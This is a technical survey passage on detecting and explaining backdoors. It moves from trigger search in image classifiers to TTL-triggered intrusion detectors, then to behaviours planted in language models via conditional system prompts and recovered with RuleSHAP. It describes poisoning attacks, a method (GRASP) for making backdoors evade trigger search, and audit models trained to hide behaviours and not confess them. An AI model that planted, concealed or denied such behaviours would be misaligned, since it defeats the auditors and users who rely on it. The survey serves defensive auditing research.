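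Patch size explains the MNIST result. Some patches in the competition measured 10 by 10 pixels, and an MNIST image is only 28 by 28. A patch that large can change one digit into another, so the search finds successful triggers in clean networks too. Whenever DeBackdoor output the wrong target label on MNIST, the label was 8, presumably because a few extra strokes turn many digits into an 8.

An AUC of 1 also does not give an auditor with a single model a threshold for deciding whether it is backdoored. Popovic and colleagues usually treat a score above 95% as a backdoor. But backdoored CIFAR-10 models averaged 75% for LIRA, an attack that adds faint noise to the image, so this threshold would miss many of them. Clean models averaged only 16% in the same search, so a lower threshold would have worked well there. In the search for warping triggers, however, clean MNIST models averaged 48%.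 An auditor should therefore run the same search on a clean model for a similar task, if one is available, before deciding what counts as a high score.

### What the TrojAI programme found

TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme, was the largest test of these methods on models that defenders had not seen before. In its final report, published in early 2026, Reese and colleagues call trigger search arguably the most successful approach in the programme's competitions. In five rounds on image classifiers between 2020 and 2022, the best trigger-search method in each round had an AUC between 0.86 and 0.93. In two rounds on models that locate objects in images, in 2022 and 2023, the best AUCs were 0.96 and 0.93.

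These are good results, but they leave a lot of uncertainty about any one model. An AUC of 0.93 corresponds roughly to a detector that catches 85% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 15% of clean ones. If one model in a hundred has a backdoor, only about 5% of that detector's alarms are real. If the detector returns only a score, the auditor can't tell which alarms those are. Statistical analysis of the weights, the programme's other main approach, is fast, but it also gives only a level of confidence and no trigger that the auditor could test.

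Trigger search took longer. In one round on models that locate objects, several existing methods needed 50 hours per model on average, while the competition allowed ten minutes. ODSCAN, a method developed in the programme, cut the time to a few hundred seconds by quickly dropping unpromising combinations of objects and target labels.

Reese and colleagues also found that many clean models have natural triggers, which are patterns that change the model's answer although nobody planted them. A model might associate cows with grass, for example. Ex-Ray, one of the programme's tools, tries to distinguish natural triggers from planted ones. It works out which internal features normally separate the original class from the target class, and treats a trigger as natural if it changes mostly those features. Adding this check raised the accuracy of Neural Cleanse by 25%. Attackers can exploit natural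 triggers too, but the distinction matters for deciding whether the vendor or a supplier tampered with the model.

Trigger search works best when the trigger is small and the same in every image, and it struggles when several triggers lead to the same label. A team in the programme also developed GRASP, a way for attackers to train backdoors that evade gradient-based search but remain effective. Methods like DeBackdoor don't use gradients, but they also refine a candidate trigger gradually, so they would probably struggle to find a backdoor that doesn't respond to near matches.

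### What each method gives the auditor

The methods in this section need different resources and produce different kinds of evidence.

| Method | What the auditor needs | What the auditor gets |
|---|---|---|
| AntidoteRT | Neuron activations and labelled images, some of them poisoned | A rule about neurons, a suspected target label and a heatmap |
| Neural Cleanse | Weights and clean images | A reconstructed patch for each label and an anomaly index |
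| DeBackdoor | Output probabilities, a few clean images and a list of trigger types | A reconstructed trigger, its target label and its success rate |
| STRIP | A running model and the images it receives | A score for each image |
| Weight analysis | Weights and, usually, many reference models | A score for the whole model |

AntidoteRT is the only method here that extracts rules in the usual sense, but its rules are not readable on their own. An auditor can use a rule such as "if neuron 12 is on and neuron 31 is off, then the answer is a wrong 7" to find which images to look at, but needs the heatmap to see which part of each image matters. If the trigger is a patch, the rule and heatmap together can give a readable statement such as "if there is a white square in the bottom right corner, then 7". If the trigger is a change of style across the whole image, the auditor may have to compare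 the flagged images by eye.

A reconstructed trigger can also be expressed as a rule that if an image contains the trigger, the model assigns it the target label. The success rate shows how often this rule holds. The auditor can stamp the trigger on clean images with known labels to make as many poisoned images as AntidoteRT needs. The rule that AntidoteRT extracts from them would show which neurons respond to the reconstructed trigger. It might also identify images with the attacker's original trigger, if both triggers activate the same neurons. In the models that Wang and colleagues examined, both triggers strongly activated the neurons most involved in the backdoor, even when the triggers looked quite different.

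## Tabular data and network traffic: finding the trigger value

Each column of a table has a meaning, unlike a pixel. In a table of network connections, for example, the columns give the number of packets, the duration and the port number. An auditor who finds the column and value that activate a backdoor can therefore write the trigger as a rule, such as "if this field equals this value, then benign". Anyone who knows what the field means can then judge whether the rule makes sense.

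Methods designed for images do not always work on tabular data. When *CatBack* (2025) adapted Neural Cleanse to a backdoor in tabular data, all the anomaly scores stayed below 2, the threshold for flagging a backdoor.

Several experiments on intrusion detectors use the time to live (TTL) field as the trigger. Every internet packet carries this number. Each router that forwards the packet lowers the number by one, and routers drop the packet when the number reaches zero so that lost packets don't circulate forever. The sender chooses the starting value, so an attacker can usually change it without breaking the attack. Bachl, Hartl and colleagues planted a TTL backdoor for this reason in *Walling up Backdoors in Intrusion Detection Systems* (2019), and Høyheim and colleagues followed their example in 2026.

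### Active paths and contributions

Høyheim and colleagues look for the trigger by asking how much each field contributes to each decision. Their method relies on a simple property of ReLU networks. A ReLU neuron either passes on its sum unchanged or outputs zero. For any one input, the auditor can delete the neurons that output zero, and the rest of the network only multiplies and adds. Its score for that input is therefore a linear function of the features:

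score = β_1·x_1 + β_2·x_2 + ... + constant

The coefficients are exact, but they hold only for inputs that switch on the same neurons. Another input may have quite different ones.

An active path is a chain of weights that leads from a feature to the output through neurons that are all on. Multiplying the weights along each active path from feature j, and adding up the products, gives the coefficient β_j. In practice, a program gets the same number by computing the gradient of the score with respect to x_j. The contribution of feature j to the decision on record i is the coefficient times the value:

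φ_ij = β_ij · x_ij

Suppose the small intrusion detector receives an input with all three warning signs and the marker t. Both hidden neurons are on, and the score is x1 + x2 + x3 − 3t − 1.5. The warning signs add 3 and the marker subtracts 3, so the score is −1.5 and the output is "benign". If t is 0, h2 is off and t contributes nothing.

A feature's contribution can differ from its effect on the score. Suppose a neuron computes ReLU(TTL − 65) and its output weight is −10. A TTL of 66 lowers the score by 10, but its contribution is −10 × 66 = −660, because the offsetting +650 is counted in the constant. Rescaling the inputs changes these numbers but doesn't remove the problem. Contributions help to spot records that the network handles differently, but the auditor should measure the effect by changing the value and running the network again.

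### From contributions to a suspicious value

Høyheim and colleagues tested the idea on about 1.9 million connection records from simulated attacks on a small company's network. Their detector had 121 input features, three hidden layers and about 10,500 weights. The trigger was a value of 66 in the field TTL_max, the highest TTL of any packet in the connection. They put it into 1% of the data, split equally between malicious and benign records, and relabelled the malicious ones as "benign".

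The search for the trigger has five steps:

1. **Compute the contributions.** The auditor takes the records that the detector calls benign, since a backdoor in an intrusion detector should turn "malicious" into "benign". Each record gets a list of 121 contributions.
2. **Reduce the dimensions.** A method called kernel PCA condenses each list into a few numbers. With the setting used here, it compares the pattern of the contributions more than their overall size.
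3. **Cluster the records.** The program HDBSCAN groups records that lie close together and sets isolated ones aside. The auditor does not have to choose the number of groups.
4. **Compare the clusters.** The largest cluster stands for normal behaviour. For each feature, the auditor takes its mean contribution in another cluster, subtracts its mean in the largest one and squares the result.
5. **Inspect the values.** The auditor looks at the features with the largest differences and checks which values they take in the unusual cluster.

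In the small network, the fourth step clearly separates the marker t from the warning signs. Among inputs that the network classifies as benign, t contributes −3 on average when t = 1 and 0 when t = 0, so the squared difference is 9. For each warning sign, the means are 3/8 and 0, so the squared difference is only 0.14.

In the experiment, the records formed two clusters, and TTL_max differed most between them. The values then gave the trigger away:

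| TTL_max | Records in the largest cluster | Records in the other cluster |
|---|---|---|
| 62 | 2,363 | 0 |
| 63 | 19,710 | 0 |
| 64 | 16,566 | 0 |
| 66 | 3 | 3,233 |

An analyst who sees this table would write the rule "if TTL_max = 66, then benign". The method supplies only a feature, a group of records and their values, so the analyst has to write that rule and decide that a TTL should not determine whether a connection is classed as an attack.

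In a test of the rule, inserting the value into malicious test traffic cut the detector's accuracy on that traffic to 5.19%, so the rule is nearly right, although the detector still catches about one triggered attack in twenty. The table doesn't show whether the network has learned "equal to 66" or "above 64", because no record has a value of 65 or 67.

Unlike AntidoteRT, this procedure needs no correct labels, because the clustering separates the triggered records even if no one has noticed a mistake. An older defence, activation clustering, also groups records, but by their activations in the last layer. It can separate the triggered records but does not identify the field responsible.

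In a second experiment, the trigger was a TTL_max of 66 combined with a TTL_min of 61. The unusual cluster contained 3,143 records, all with both values, and the two fields differed most between the clusters. But 430 triggered records, 12% of all triggered records, were in the largest cluster, compared with 3 in the first experiment. The differences in contribution were also smaller, and Høyheim and colleagues suspect that the method is weaker against triggers with several fields. An analyst would write "if TTL_max = 66 and TTL_min = 61, then benign", and would then have to test each value separately to see whether both are needed.

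These triggers were fairly easy to find. Both 66 and 61 lie outside the normal range, so anyone with the data could have spotted them by listing the rare values in each column. The contributions would be more valuable where many columns have odd values and the auditor needs to know which of them the network uses, or where the trigger is an unusual combination of ordinary values. The triggered records were also not especially rare in the clustering. In the first experiment, they made up 7.7% of the records in the two clusters, compared with 1% of the data as a whole. It is unclear how well the method would work if only one record in a thousand contained the trigger.

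### Removing the trigger's paths

Once the auditor knows the trigger field, they can use the same paths to repair the detector without retraining it. Høyheim and colleagues count how often each active path occurs in the triggered and normal clusters, ignoring paths with 50 uses or fewer. They then zero the weights connecting the trigger field to the first hidden layer along the triggered cluster's paths. The detector may also use some of these weights for ordinary traffic, so it needs testing after the repair.

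The table shows accuracy before and after the repair.

| Trigger | Traffic | Before, clean | Before, triggered | After, clean | After, triggered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One value | Malicious | 91.34% | 5.19% | 90.91% | 90.91% |
| One value | Benign | 99.48% | 99.98% | 99.50% | 98.90% |
| Two values | Malicious | 90.91% | 0.00% | 90.91% | 90.48% |
| Two values | Benign | 99.57% | 99.99% | 99.71% | 99.96% |

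With the one-value trigger, the repaired detector catches as many triggered attacks as clean ones. All the figures for malicious traffic are consistent with a test set of 231 malicious connections. If that is its size, the drop from 91.34% to 90.91% on clean attacks is a single connection. Cutting only the links from the TTL fields restored detection, so those links must have carried the backdoor.

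By contrast, Bachl and colleagues could not remove their TTL backdoor by pruning. Pruning deletes the neurons that are least active on clean data, since these may be there for the trigger. It failed whether they pruned all layers, only the last or only the first. They measured how closely each neuron's activity followed the presence of the trigger and found that most neurons served both the backdoor and ordinary traffic. Further training on clean data barely helped, and took more computation than training a new model.

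Deleting a whole neuron that handles both the backdoor trigger and ordinary traffic makes the network worse at handling ordinary traffic. Cutting only one field's link to that neuron is more precise, which may be why the newer method worked. The method still requires triggered and clean traffic to take noticeably different paths through the network, which might not happen in the larger network that Bachl and colleagues used, with five layers of 512 neurons each.

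### What the experiments leave open

Høyheim and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is limited. They used one simulated dataset, planted the backdoor and trained the detector themselves, and did not compare their method with others on the same data. The method also requires piecewise-linear activation functions, such as ReLU.

The method needs data that contains the trigger, which is a more serious obstacle for auditors who have only the finished model. If no record has a TTL_max of 66, the trigger's paths never become active and there is no second cluster. Unlike several other defences, however, the method does not need a separate set of trusted clean data.

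The method also cannot distinguish a backdoor from a strong legitimate feature or an accident of the data. *In Search of netUnicorn* (2023) describes such an accident. Researchers trained four detectors on traffic from a university campus and extracted a decision tree from each. All four trees began with the test "TTL ≤ 63". Nobody had planted this rule. It arose because the layout of the campus network gave almost all the machines that generated benign traffic the same TTL. The detectors scored perfectly on the training data, but their F1 scores fell to between 0.56 and 0.66 on traffic from commercial cloud networks. An auditor who found the rule would have good reason to object to it, but not to accuse the supplier of sabotage.

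### Looking for the value without triggered data

An auditor who has no triggered records can sweep one feature at a time through its possible values. Bachl and colleagues did this for many records at once with partial dependence plots, which show how a model's average output changes with one feature. For feature j and value w, the height of the curve is

the average of f(x with x_j set to w) over all records x,

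where f is the model's score for "malicious". In the small network, with all combinations of warning signs equally likely, the curve for t starts at 0.5 when t = 0 and drops to 0 when t = 1.

Their trigger was subtler than a TTL of 66. They changed the TTL of a connection's first packet by one, which made the standard deviation of the TTL within the connection nonzero. Packets in the same connection nearly always have the same TTL. In a dataset of more than 2.3 million connections, only 965 showed any variation. The poisoned network learned the trigger almost perfectly, and its curve had a deep notch at small values of the standard deviation. The notch was suspicious because there is no good reason for a tiny variation in TTL to make a connection safe.

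The plots need only a model's scores and some ordinary records, so they are a useful complement to active paths. Like other sweeps, they can miss a trigger that needs two values together. They also work poorly if nearly all the records are benign, because the average score is already low and can't fall much further. Drawing the curve from malicious records alone works better. For the detector that Høyheim and colleagues poisoned, the curve would then show an obvious, steep drop at a TTL_max of 66.

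Bachl and colleagues also found an equally strange curve for the mean TTL. It arose because attack and normal traffic had different TTLs in both of their datasets, not because of their backdoor.

They had more success pruning random forests, which are collections of decision trees. A backdoor that uses values absent from clean data is likely to sit in leaves (end points of the trees) that no clean record reaches. They removed the least used leaves first and broke ties by removing those closest to the top, because a simple trigger should need few tests. On one dataset, this cut the backdoor's success rate to nearly zero, and accuracy stayed above 99% even with 90% of the leaves gone. On the other, about 30% of triggered attacks still got through, because some normal connections also had a varying TTL. An auditor who has extracted a tree using suspect data could similarly run trusted clean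 data through it and read the short rules that no clean record satisfies.

### Rule lists for a whole detector

Contributions highlight one group of records at a time, while Ables, Childers and colleagues (2024), in *Eclectic Rule Extraction for Explainability*, tried to describe an entire intrusion detector with rules. Their method resembles ECLAIRE. For each hidden layer, it fits a decision tree that predicts the network's answers from the layer's activations. But it then fits a single second tree that predicts the first tree's answers from the original input features, rather than translating the first tree's rules one by one. It adds the second tree's paths to the list of rules.

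The table shows fidelity ("model prediction accuracy" in the paper) and test accuracy ("ground truth accuracy") for two public datasets, with the trees either unrestricted in size or limited to ten leaves.

| Dataset | Tree size | Rules | Fidelity | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNSW-NB15 | Unlimited | 2,380 | 99.1% | 93.6% |
| UNSW-NB15 | 10 leaves | 19 | 94.7% | 90.9% |
| CIC-IDS-2017 | Unlimited | 1,686 | 99.9% | 93.1% |
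| CIC-IDS-2017 | 10 leaves | 20 | 97.6% | 91.5% |

The hidden layers contribute less to the high fidelity than it might seem. The second tree uses only the input features and the first tree's answers. If the first tree is nearly perfect, its answers are almost the same as the network's, so the method is close to fitting an ordinary tree to the network's inputs and outputs, and is about as likely as that tree to miss a rare trigger.

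Ables and colleagues did not plant a backdoor, so their results do not show whether the rules would reveal one. Their longest list has over 2,400 rules, and they suggest sorting by how often each rule is used, which would push a rare trigger towards the end. One of their example rules for "benign" has five conditions, including a sender TTL above 0.24 on a rescaled axis. They used the same two datasets in which Bachl and colleagues had found natural differences in TTL, so an auditor looking for TTL conditions would find some even in a detector with no backdoor. To judge the rule, the auditor would also have to convert 0.24 back to a real TTL.

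### Detectors with built-in rules

Recent systems make rules part of the detector instead of extracting them afterwards. DeepWeave (Saad, Bardhi and colleagues, 2026) combines a neural network with named rules for each type of attack. A program finds the features that best separate an attack from benign traffic, sets thresholds based on the spread of benign values, and joins up to three conditions into a rule. For example, one rule for denial-of-service attacks requires destination port 80 and a certain flag that closes connections.

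Each rule must pass a test on separate traffic before it gets one of three roles. In the table, precision is the share of a rule's matching records that belong to the intended class, and recall is the share of that class that the rule matches. The last column gives the precision of the rules' decisions on new test traffic.

| Role | What the rule can do | Requirement | False alarms on benign traffic | Precision on test traffic |
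|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient | Identify an attack by itself | Precision of at least 90% | At most 1.5% | 90.2% to 99.7% |
| Helper | Support the neural network's verdict | Recall of at least 35% | At most 5% | 59.3% to 96.8% |
| Disqualifier | Rule out a type of attack | Precision of at least 90% | At most 2% | 99.0% |

The figures in the last column, which Saad and colleagues call "clause fidelity", measure agreement with the correct labels, not with a network's predictions. They are therefore not comparable with the fidelity that Ables and colleagues report.

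Three other measures come closer to showing that the rules explain the detector's decisions. Every attack alert in the evaluation could be traced to a named rule. Removing the responsible rule's conditions (2.4 on average) cut the probability of the predicted class to 0.11 of its original value. In an ordinary neural network, removing the top feature chosen by either of two standard explanation methods left the probability at 0.90 or more of its original value. When the detector was trained five times on different samples, 96.4% of the test records were decided by the same rule from run to run, though this agreement was easier to achieve because the list of rules was fixed beforehand.

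All this concerns alerts that are raised, but a backdoor suppresses alerts. Whether DeepWeave would resist one depends on how it combines its neural network and its rules. In one version, a sufficient rule can raise an alert on its own, so a trigger that affects only the network might not suppress it. Another version raises an alert only if the network also flags the traffic, so a backdoor in the network could block every alert. A third uses the rules only when the network's confidence is low, but a backdoored network usually has high confidence, so the rules would usually go unused. An attacker could also poison the labelled traffic from which the rules are derived.

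Saad and colleagues tested attackers who delay, pad or add packets to escape detection, but they did not alter the training data. Neither their study nor the one by Ables and colleagues shows that the rules would expose a planted backdoor.

*IDSForge* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) goes further and uses only rules at run time. A neural network learns ranges of values from benign traffic, such as an average packet length between 120 and 860 bytes, and a program turns these into rules. The detector flags any connection that matches none of them. Since the rules are the detector, their fidelity is 100% by definition. The best extraction method in the comparison explained a separate neural detector and disagreed with it on 5% to 7% of connections.

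This kind of detector would make one part of an audit much simpler. Any attack that gets through must match a rule, so a program can search the list for rules that accept a suspicious value. For one dataset the list has 15,850 rules, and many may accept a TTL of 66 because they have no condition on the TTL. The auditor would still have to work out which of these rules let attacks through. If an attacker slipped malicious connections into the supposedly benign training traffic, the list would include rules that accept them. The main experiments do not cover that case.

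## Language models: recovering planted behaviour from prompts and answers

A prompt to a language model is a sequence of words or word pieces, without the columns that an auditor can use to write rules about a table of network connections. With a vocabulary of perhaps 50,000 pieces, there are about 10^94 possible prompts of only 20 pieces. A decision tree could test whether a certain piece is in a certain position, but the resulting rule would stop applying if someone rephrased the request.

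The answers are just as hard to work with. Fidelity makes sense for labels, but a language model asked to explain air pollution writes several paragraphs, and no readable rule will reproduce them word for word. For free text, the auditor therefore has to decide first what to measure. Text classification avoids this problem because the output is already a label, and Agiollo, Cavalcante Siebert and Murukanna extracted logic programs that stand in for language models on such tasks.

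Sovrano planted behaviours in language models to test extraction methods, and converted both prompts and answers into numbers so that rule extraction could again work on a table.

### Turning text into a table

All the prompts in the study ask a model to explain a topic, such as air pollution. The model first rates each topic from 1 to 5 on 11 properties, according to how texts across the web usually portray it:

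- how conceptually dense, technically complicated and interdisciplinary the topic is
- how common, unambiguous and socially controversial it is
- how positive, negative and neutral the tone of the texts is
- how much the topic's treatment varies between regions and over time

Each answer then gets seven scores. Software measures its length in characters, readability (using the Gunning fog index), sentiment and subjectivity. The language model itself rates the answer from 1 to 5 on information overload, oversimplification and framing (wording that steers the reader's opinion).

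From then on, the method uses only the scores, not the text. Each topic is a row of 11 input scores and seven output scores. A rule might be "if commonality is at most 2 and positivity is at least 3, then the answer is long".

The topics have to cover the range of each property for rule extraction to work. Sovrano asked each model for at least 60 topics for every rating of every property, in each of three fields (climate action, health and gender equality). After he removed near-duplicates, each model had between 4,180 and 10,544 topics.

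If a trigger is "controversial topics", the audited model's own ratings of the topics are a reasonable guide, because the trigger depends on which topics that model treats as controversial. However, a model trained to hide its behaviour could also give misleading ratings. An auditor could have a second model rate the same topics and investigate large differences.

### What SHAP measures

RuleSHAP, Sovrano's extraction method, combines two older methods, SHAP and RuleFit. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP to divide the credit for a single output among the input features. The calculation starts with every feature at a background value. It switches the features to their real values one at a time and records how much the output changes at each step. Because the changes depend on the order, SHAP averages them over all possible orders.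 For feature i out of M features, this gives

φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! · (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] · [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ],

where S runs over all sets of features that do not include i, |S| is the number of features in S, and f(S) is the output when only the features in S have their real values.

For example, suppose the small intrusion detector outputs 1 for "malicious" and 0 for "benign", every background value is 0, and the input has all three warning signs and the marker t. In half of all orders of switching the inputs on, at least two warning signs come before t, so switching t on changes the output from 1 to 0. In the other half, t changes nothing. The SHAP value of t is therefore −1/2. Each warning sign gets +1/6, and the four values add up to 0, the difference between the output for this input and the background output.

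SHAP values show which features matter, but not the rule that combines them. Suppose a model writes long answers only about topics that are both obscure and positive. SHAP adds the two properties in each order and averages the effect of each. For a topic with both properties, the answer becomes long when the second is added, so each property gets half the credit. If the model instead writes long answers about topics that are obscure or positive, the answer becomes long when the first is added, and each property again gets half. An auditor who saw only the SHAP values for this topic could not tell "and" from "or".

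### How RuleFit chooses its rules

RuleFit does produce rules. Friedman and Popescu (2008), in *Predictive Learning via Rule Ensembles*, described it as a way to make accurate predictions from simple, readable parts. In Sovrano's study, it predicts one of the answer scores from the topic ratings:

1. **Grow many small trees.** A technique called gradient boosting fits the trees one after another, each to the errors that the earlier ones have left.
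2. **Read a rule from every point in each tree.** RuleFit uses the intermediate points as well as the end points, so a tree with five end points gives eight rules, some of them very short.
3. **Give each rule a weight.** A regression predicts the score by adding up the weights of all the rules that a topic satisfies.
4. **Rank the rules.** RuleFit multiplies the size of each weight by the factor based on support that pushes rare rules down the list.

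In step 3, let v_n be the answer score for topic n, and let X_nk be 1 if the topic satisfies rule k and 0 if it does not. The regression, known as LASSO, chooses the weights w_k that minimise

½ · Σ_n (v_n − Σ_k X_nk · w_k)² + α · Σ_k |w_k|.

The first term is small when the predictions are good. The second penalizes large weights and sets most of them to exactly zero. In Friedman and Popescu's experiments, about a tenth of the rules typically kept a nonzero weight.

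This penalty also works against rare rules, before any ranking takes place. Suppose that a rule matches n topics, that their score is higher by Δ, and that no other rule explains the difference. Minimising the formula for this one rule gives it a weight of

Δ − α/n,

or zero if this is negative. If α is 50 and Δ is 1, a rule that matches 50 topics or fewer disappears. Friedman and Popescu chose to treat rare rules this way because such rules rest on few observations and make the predictions less stable.

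### What RuleSHAP changes

RuleSHAP uses SHAP values to direct both the growth of the trees and the choice of rules. It has five steps:

1. **Compute SHAP values for every topic.** This normally means changing some features and running the model again, but nobody can ask a model about "the same topic, only less common". RuleSHAP instead looks for an existing topic whose ratings are as close as possible to the changed ones.
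2. **Calculate a weight for each property.** RuleSHAP takes the absolute SHAP values of a property over all topics and adds their standard deviation to their mean. It then rescales the results so that the weights of all the properties add up to 1.
3. **Grow the trees with these weights.** At each level of a tree, the program draws about one property at random and may only test that one. Properties with a higher weight come up more often.
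4. **Adjust the penalty.** Let ρ_k be the average weight of the properties in rule k. The penalty becomes α · Σ_k |w_k| / ρ_k, so rules about important properties are more likely to survive.
5. **Rank the rules by |w_k| alone.** The factor based on support is gone.

The first step depends on having enough topics. Eleven ratings from 1 to 5 allow about 49 million combinations, and even the largest set has only 10,544 topics, so the closest match will often differ from the combination that SHAP needs.

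Dropping the support factor helps rare triggers, but the SHAP weights can make them harder to find. Sovrano did not test this, but the small network gives a rough estimate of the effect. If t = 1 in 1% of inputs and all combinations of warning signs are equally likely, t gets a weight of 0.024 and each warning sign gets 0.325. Without the standard deviation, the weight of t would be only 0.004. The trees would therefore seldom test t. By the calculation above, with α/ρ in place of α, the rule "if t = 1" would also need about 13 times as many matching inputs as an equally strong rule about one warning sign.

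### The planted behaviours

Sovrano tested the methods on GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o and two versions of Llama 3.1, all of them now old models. He planted three sets of behaviours in each:

| Set | Condition | Instruction to the model | Trigger–effect pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One condition | Commonality is at most 4 | Write one short sentence (for other topics, at least three long paragraphs) | 3 |
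| Conjunctive | Commonality is at most 2 and positivity is at least 3 | Write several paragraphs; if positivity is at least 4, also sound sceptical and frustrated | 5 |
| Non-convex | As in the conjunctive set, plus a separate condition that interdisciplinarity is 1, 3 or 5 | As in the conjunctive set, plus convoluted language under the new condition | 6 |

Each pair links a condition to one answer score that it should affect. A "non-convex" condition has gaps. Ratings of 1, 3 and 5 activate it, but 2 and 4 do not. A conjunction of thresholds can only describe an unbroken range, so an exact description needs three rules.

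These behaviours came from instructions in the system prompt (text that a model's operator puts before the user's request), not from poisoned training data. A short program looked up each topic's ratings and added the instruction only if the condition held. In the one-condition set, for example, the topic "Age and Gender Parity Measures" had a commonality of 2, so the model was told to be brief and wrote a single sentence. For air pollution, which had a commonality of 5, it wrote three long paragraphs.

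### How many triggers came back

Five models and 14 pairs give 70 cases. Sovrano reports mean reciprocal rank with a cutoff of one (MRR@1), which is the share of cases in which the exact planted rule ranked first. Each answer score has its own list of rules, so the planted rule is ranked only against other rules for the affected score.

| Set | Cases | First with RuleFit | First with RuleSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
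| One condition | 15 | 6 (0.40) | 10 (0.67) |
| Conjunctive | 25 | 8 (0.32) | 18 (0.72) |
| Non-convex | 30 | 8 (0.27) | 12 (0.40) |
| All | 70 | 22 (0.314) | 40 (0.571) |

A single decision tree fitted to the same scores never recovered a trigger exactly. Sovrano says that such trees tend to overfit, meaning they fit chance patterns in the data. One unnecessary condition in a long path is enough to prevent an exact match, whereas RuleFit and RuleSHAP can also choose short rules from the upper parts of their trees.

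Most of RuleSHAP's advantage comes from how it grows trees. When Sovrano removed the SHAP weights from that step, only 13 of the 70 rules ranked first. When he removed them only from the penalty, 33 did. SHAP on its own was less reliable. For the one-condition set, it failed to rank commonality as the most important property in three of the five models.

RuleSHAP did best on GPT-4o, where it ranked 11 of 14 rules first, and worst on GPT-3.5 Turbo, where it ranked only 5 first. GPT-3.5 Turbo had also produced the fewest topics. Sovrano found that most of the errors on GPT-3.5 Turbo were near misses and involved the three answer scores that the model itself had assigned. Across all five models, RuleSHAP ranked 20 of 30 rules first for scores measured by software, but only 20 of 40 for scores that the model had assigned. An auditor should therefore prefer measured scores where a suitable one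 exists.

The condition with gaps explains only part of the drop on the non-convex set. That set repeats the five conjunctive pairs and adds one new pair. RuleSHAP recovered at most 12 of the 25 repeated cases, and that assumes it missed the new pair in every model. It recovered 18 when the same pairs were planted without the extra instruction. One behaviour can evidently make another harder to find. For example, convoluted language probably changes the length of an answer as well as its readability.

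Some of the misses may have been due to the models rather than the extraction methods. Sovrano checked whether a property and an answer score were related using distance correlation, which also detects nonlinear relationships and is zero only if there is no relationship. The distance correlation between interdisciplinarity and readability was 0.85 for the larger Llama model and 0.06 for the smaller one. The smaller model seems to have largely ignored the instruction to write convoluted text, which would leave very little for any method to recover. RuleSHAP ranked only one of the six non-convex rules first for this model.

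The rule lists contained between about 900 and 2,300 rules per model, and RuleSHAP's list was shorter than RuleFit's in every case. An auditor who reads only the top of each list loses little, because counting rules in the first ten places, with less credit for lower ones, raises RuleSHAP's average only from 0.57 to 0.62.

### Exact matches and near misses

An extracted rule can be right even if its thresholds differ from the planted ones. For example, a method might return "commonality ≤ 2.5 and positivity > 2.5" when the planted condition is "commonality at most 2 and positivity at least 3".

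The two conditions pick out the same topics because ratings are whole numbers, and no topic can have a commonality between 2 and 2.5 or a positivity between 2.5 and 3. A tree places its threshold between two values that occur in the data, and any threshold in that gap splits the data the same way. An auditor could read this rule as "obscure topics with a fairly positive image get long answers" and test it with new topics.

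Suppose the method instead returns "commonality ≤ 3.5 and positivity > 2.5". This condition wrongly includes topics with a commonality of 3. If all 25 combinations of the two ratings were equally frequent, the planted condition would cover 6 of them and the extracted condition would cover 9.

Such a rule scores zero on MRR@1, although it covers every topic with the trigger and would show an auditor where to look. Sovrano points out that exact matching can therefore understate a method's performance but never overstate it.

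### How far the result carries over to poisoned models

In these experiments, the program around the language model detected the trigger, using the same ratings that RuleSHAP later received. RuleSHAP was in effect reconstructing an if-statement in that program from its effects. A model with a trained-in backdoor would have to recognise the trigger itself. It might respond to something close to "obscure and positive" that none of the ratings measures exactly, and it might respond inconsistently.

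The triggers were also common. If the ratings were evenly spread, the conjunctive condition for long answers would hold for about a quarter of all topics. The triggers used only three of the 11 properties, and the 14 pairs reuse a handful of conditions, so the results cover a small range of possible backdoors.

The test is still worth taking seriously because hidden instructions are a real way to plant a backdoor, for example in a customised assistant that one company builds on another company's model. *Instruction Backdoor Attacks Against Customized LLMs* (2024) demonstrates such attacks using particular words, sentence structures and meanings as triggers. A customer who cannot see the system prompt would have to look for the backdoor under much the same conditions as in the RuleSHAP tests, at least for triggers based on meaning.

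Poisoned training can also produce similar behaviour. *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection* (2023) describes an attack that pairs ordinary requests on a chosen subject with the answers a model would give if it had received an extra instruction. The training data never includes the instruction, but the model learns to behave as if it had received the instruction. Because RuleSHAP uses only prompts and answers, it could in principle find this behaviour regardless of its origin, provided that the ratings capture the subject and the scores capture the effect.

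RuleSHAP's performance in practice is hard to predict. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, built 56 language models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours that it does not admit to when asked. How well their audits worked depended greatly on the training method. Models trained on synthetic documents were easier to audit than models trained on demonstrations, and stronger training against confessing made audits harder. RuleSHAP does not rely on confessions, which may be an advantage, but its score of 0.571 may not hold for such models.

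A fairer test would be to train the same 14 pairs into a model and run the same extraction. The difference between the two scores would show how much of the success depended on the program that applied the conditions.

### Rules in models without planted behaviour

Sovrano also applied RuleSHAP to the unmodified models, using more than 30,000 topics and looking at the top five rules for each answer score. He found many regular patterns. GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and the smaller Llama model explained common topics in simpler language. All the models wrote more positively about topics with a positive image. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini gave longer and less subjective answers about technically complicated topics.

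Most of these rules sound harmless, and some describe what a good writer would do, but they have the same form as the planted ones. For the smaller Llama model, one rule was that topics with a conceptual density of at most 3 and a neutrality above 3 get shorter answers. Nobody planted this rule, but it combines two properties to predict an effect on length, much like the conjunctive trigger. An auditor who found it in a suspect model could not conclude that someone had tampered with it.

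The correlations behind the rules were mostly modest. For GPT-4o, the correlation between commonality and simpler language was about −0.22, and the correlation between technical complexity and length was about 0.3. The rule linking interdisciplinary topics to harder language had a correlation of only about 0.05, and Sovrano warns that it may not be real. In GPT-4o mini, the planted one-condition behaviour had a distance correlation of 0.87 with answer length. The two kinds of correlation are not directly comparable, but a rule with a much stronger effect than the other rules deserves attention first.

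A clean reference model would help more. An auditor could extract rules from both the suspect model and the reference, using the same topics and ratings, and look at the rules that appear only for the suspect model. For a hidden system prompt, the ideal reference is the same model without that prompt, if the auditor can access it.

### Triggers that the ratings cannot express

The most serious limit is that RuleSHAP's rules can only use the 11 ratings chosen to describe each prompt. If two prompts have the same ratings, every rule treats them the same way, even if one contains an attacker's codeword, and more data can't change this. The prompts in the study were also all plain requests to explain a topic, so a codeword would probably never have appeared in them.

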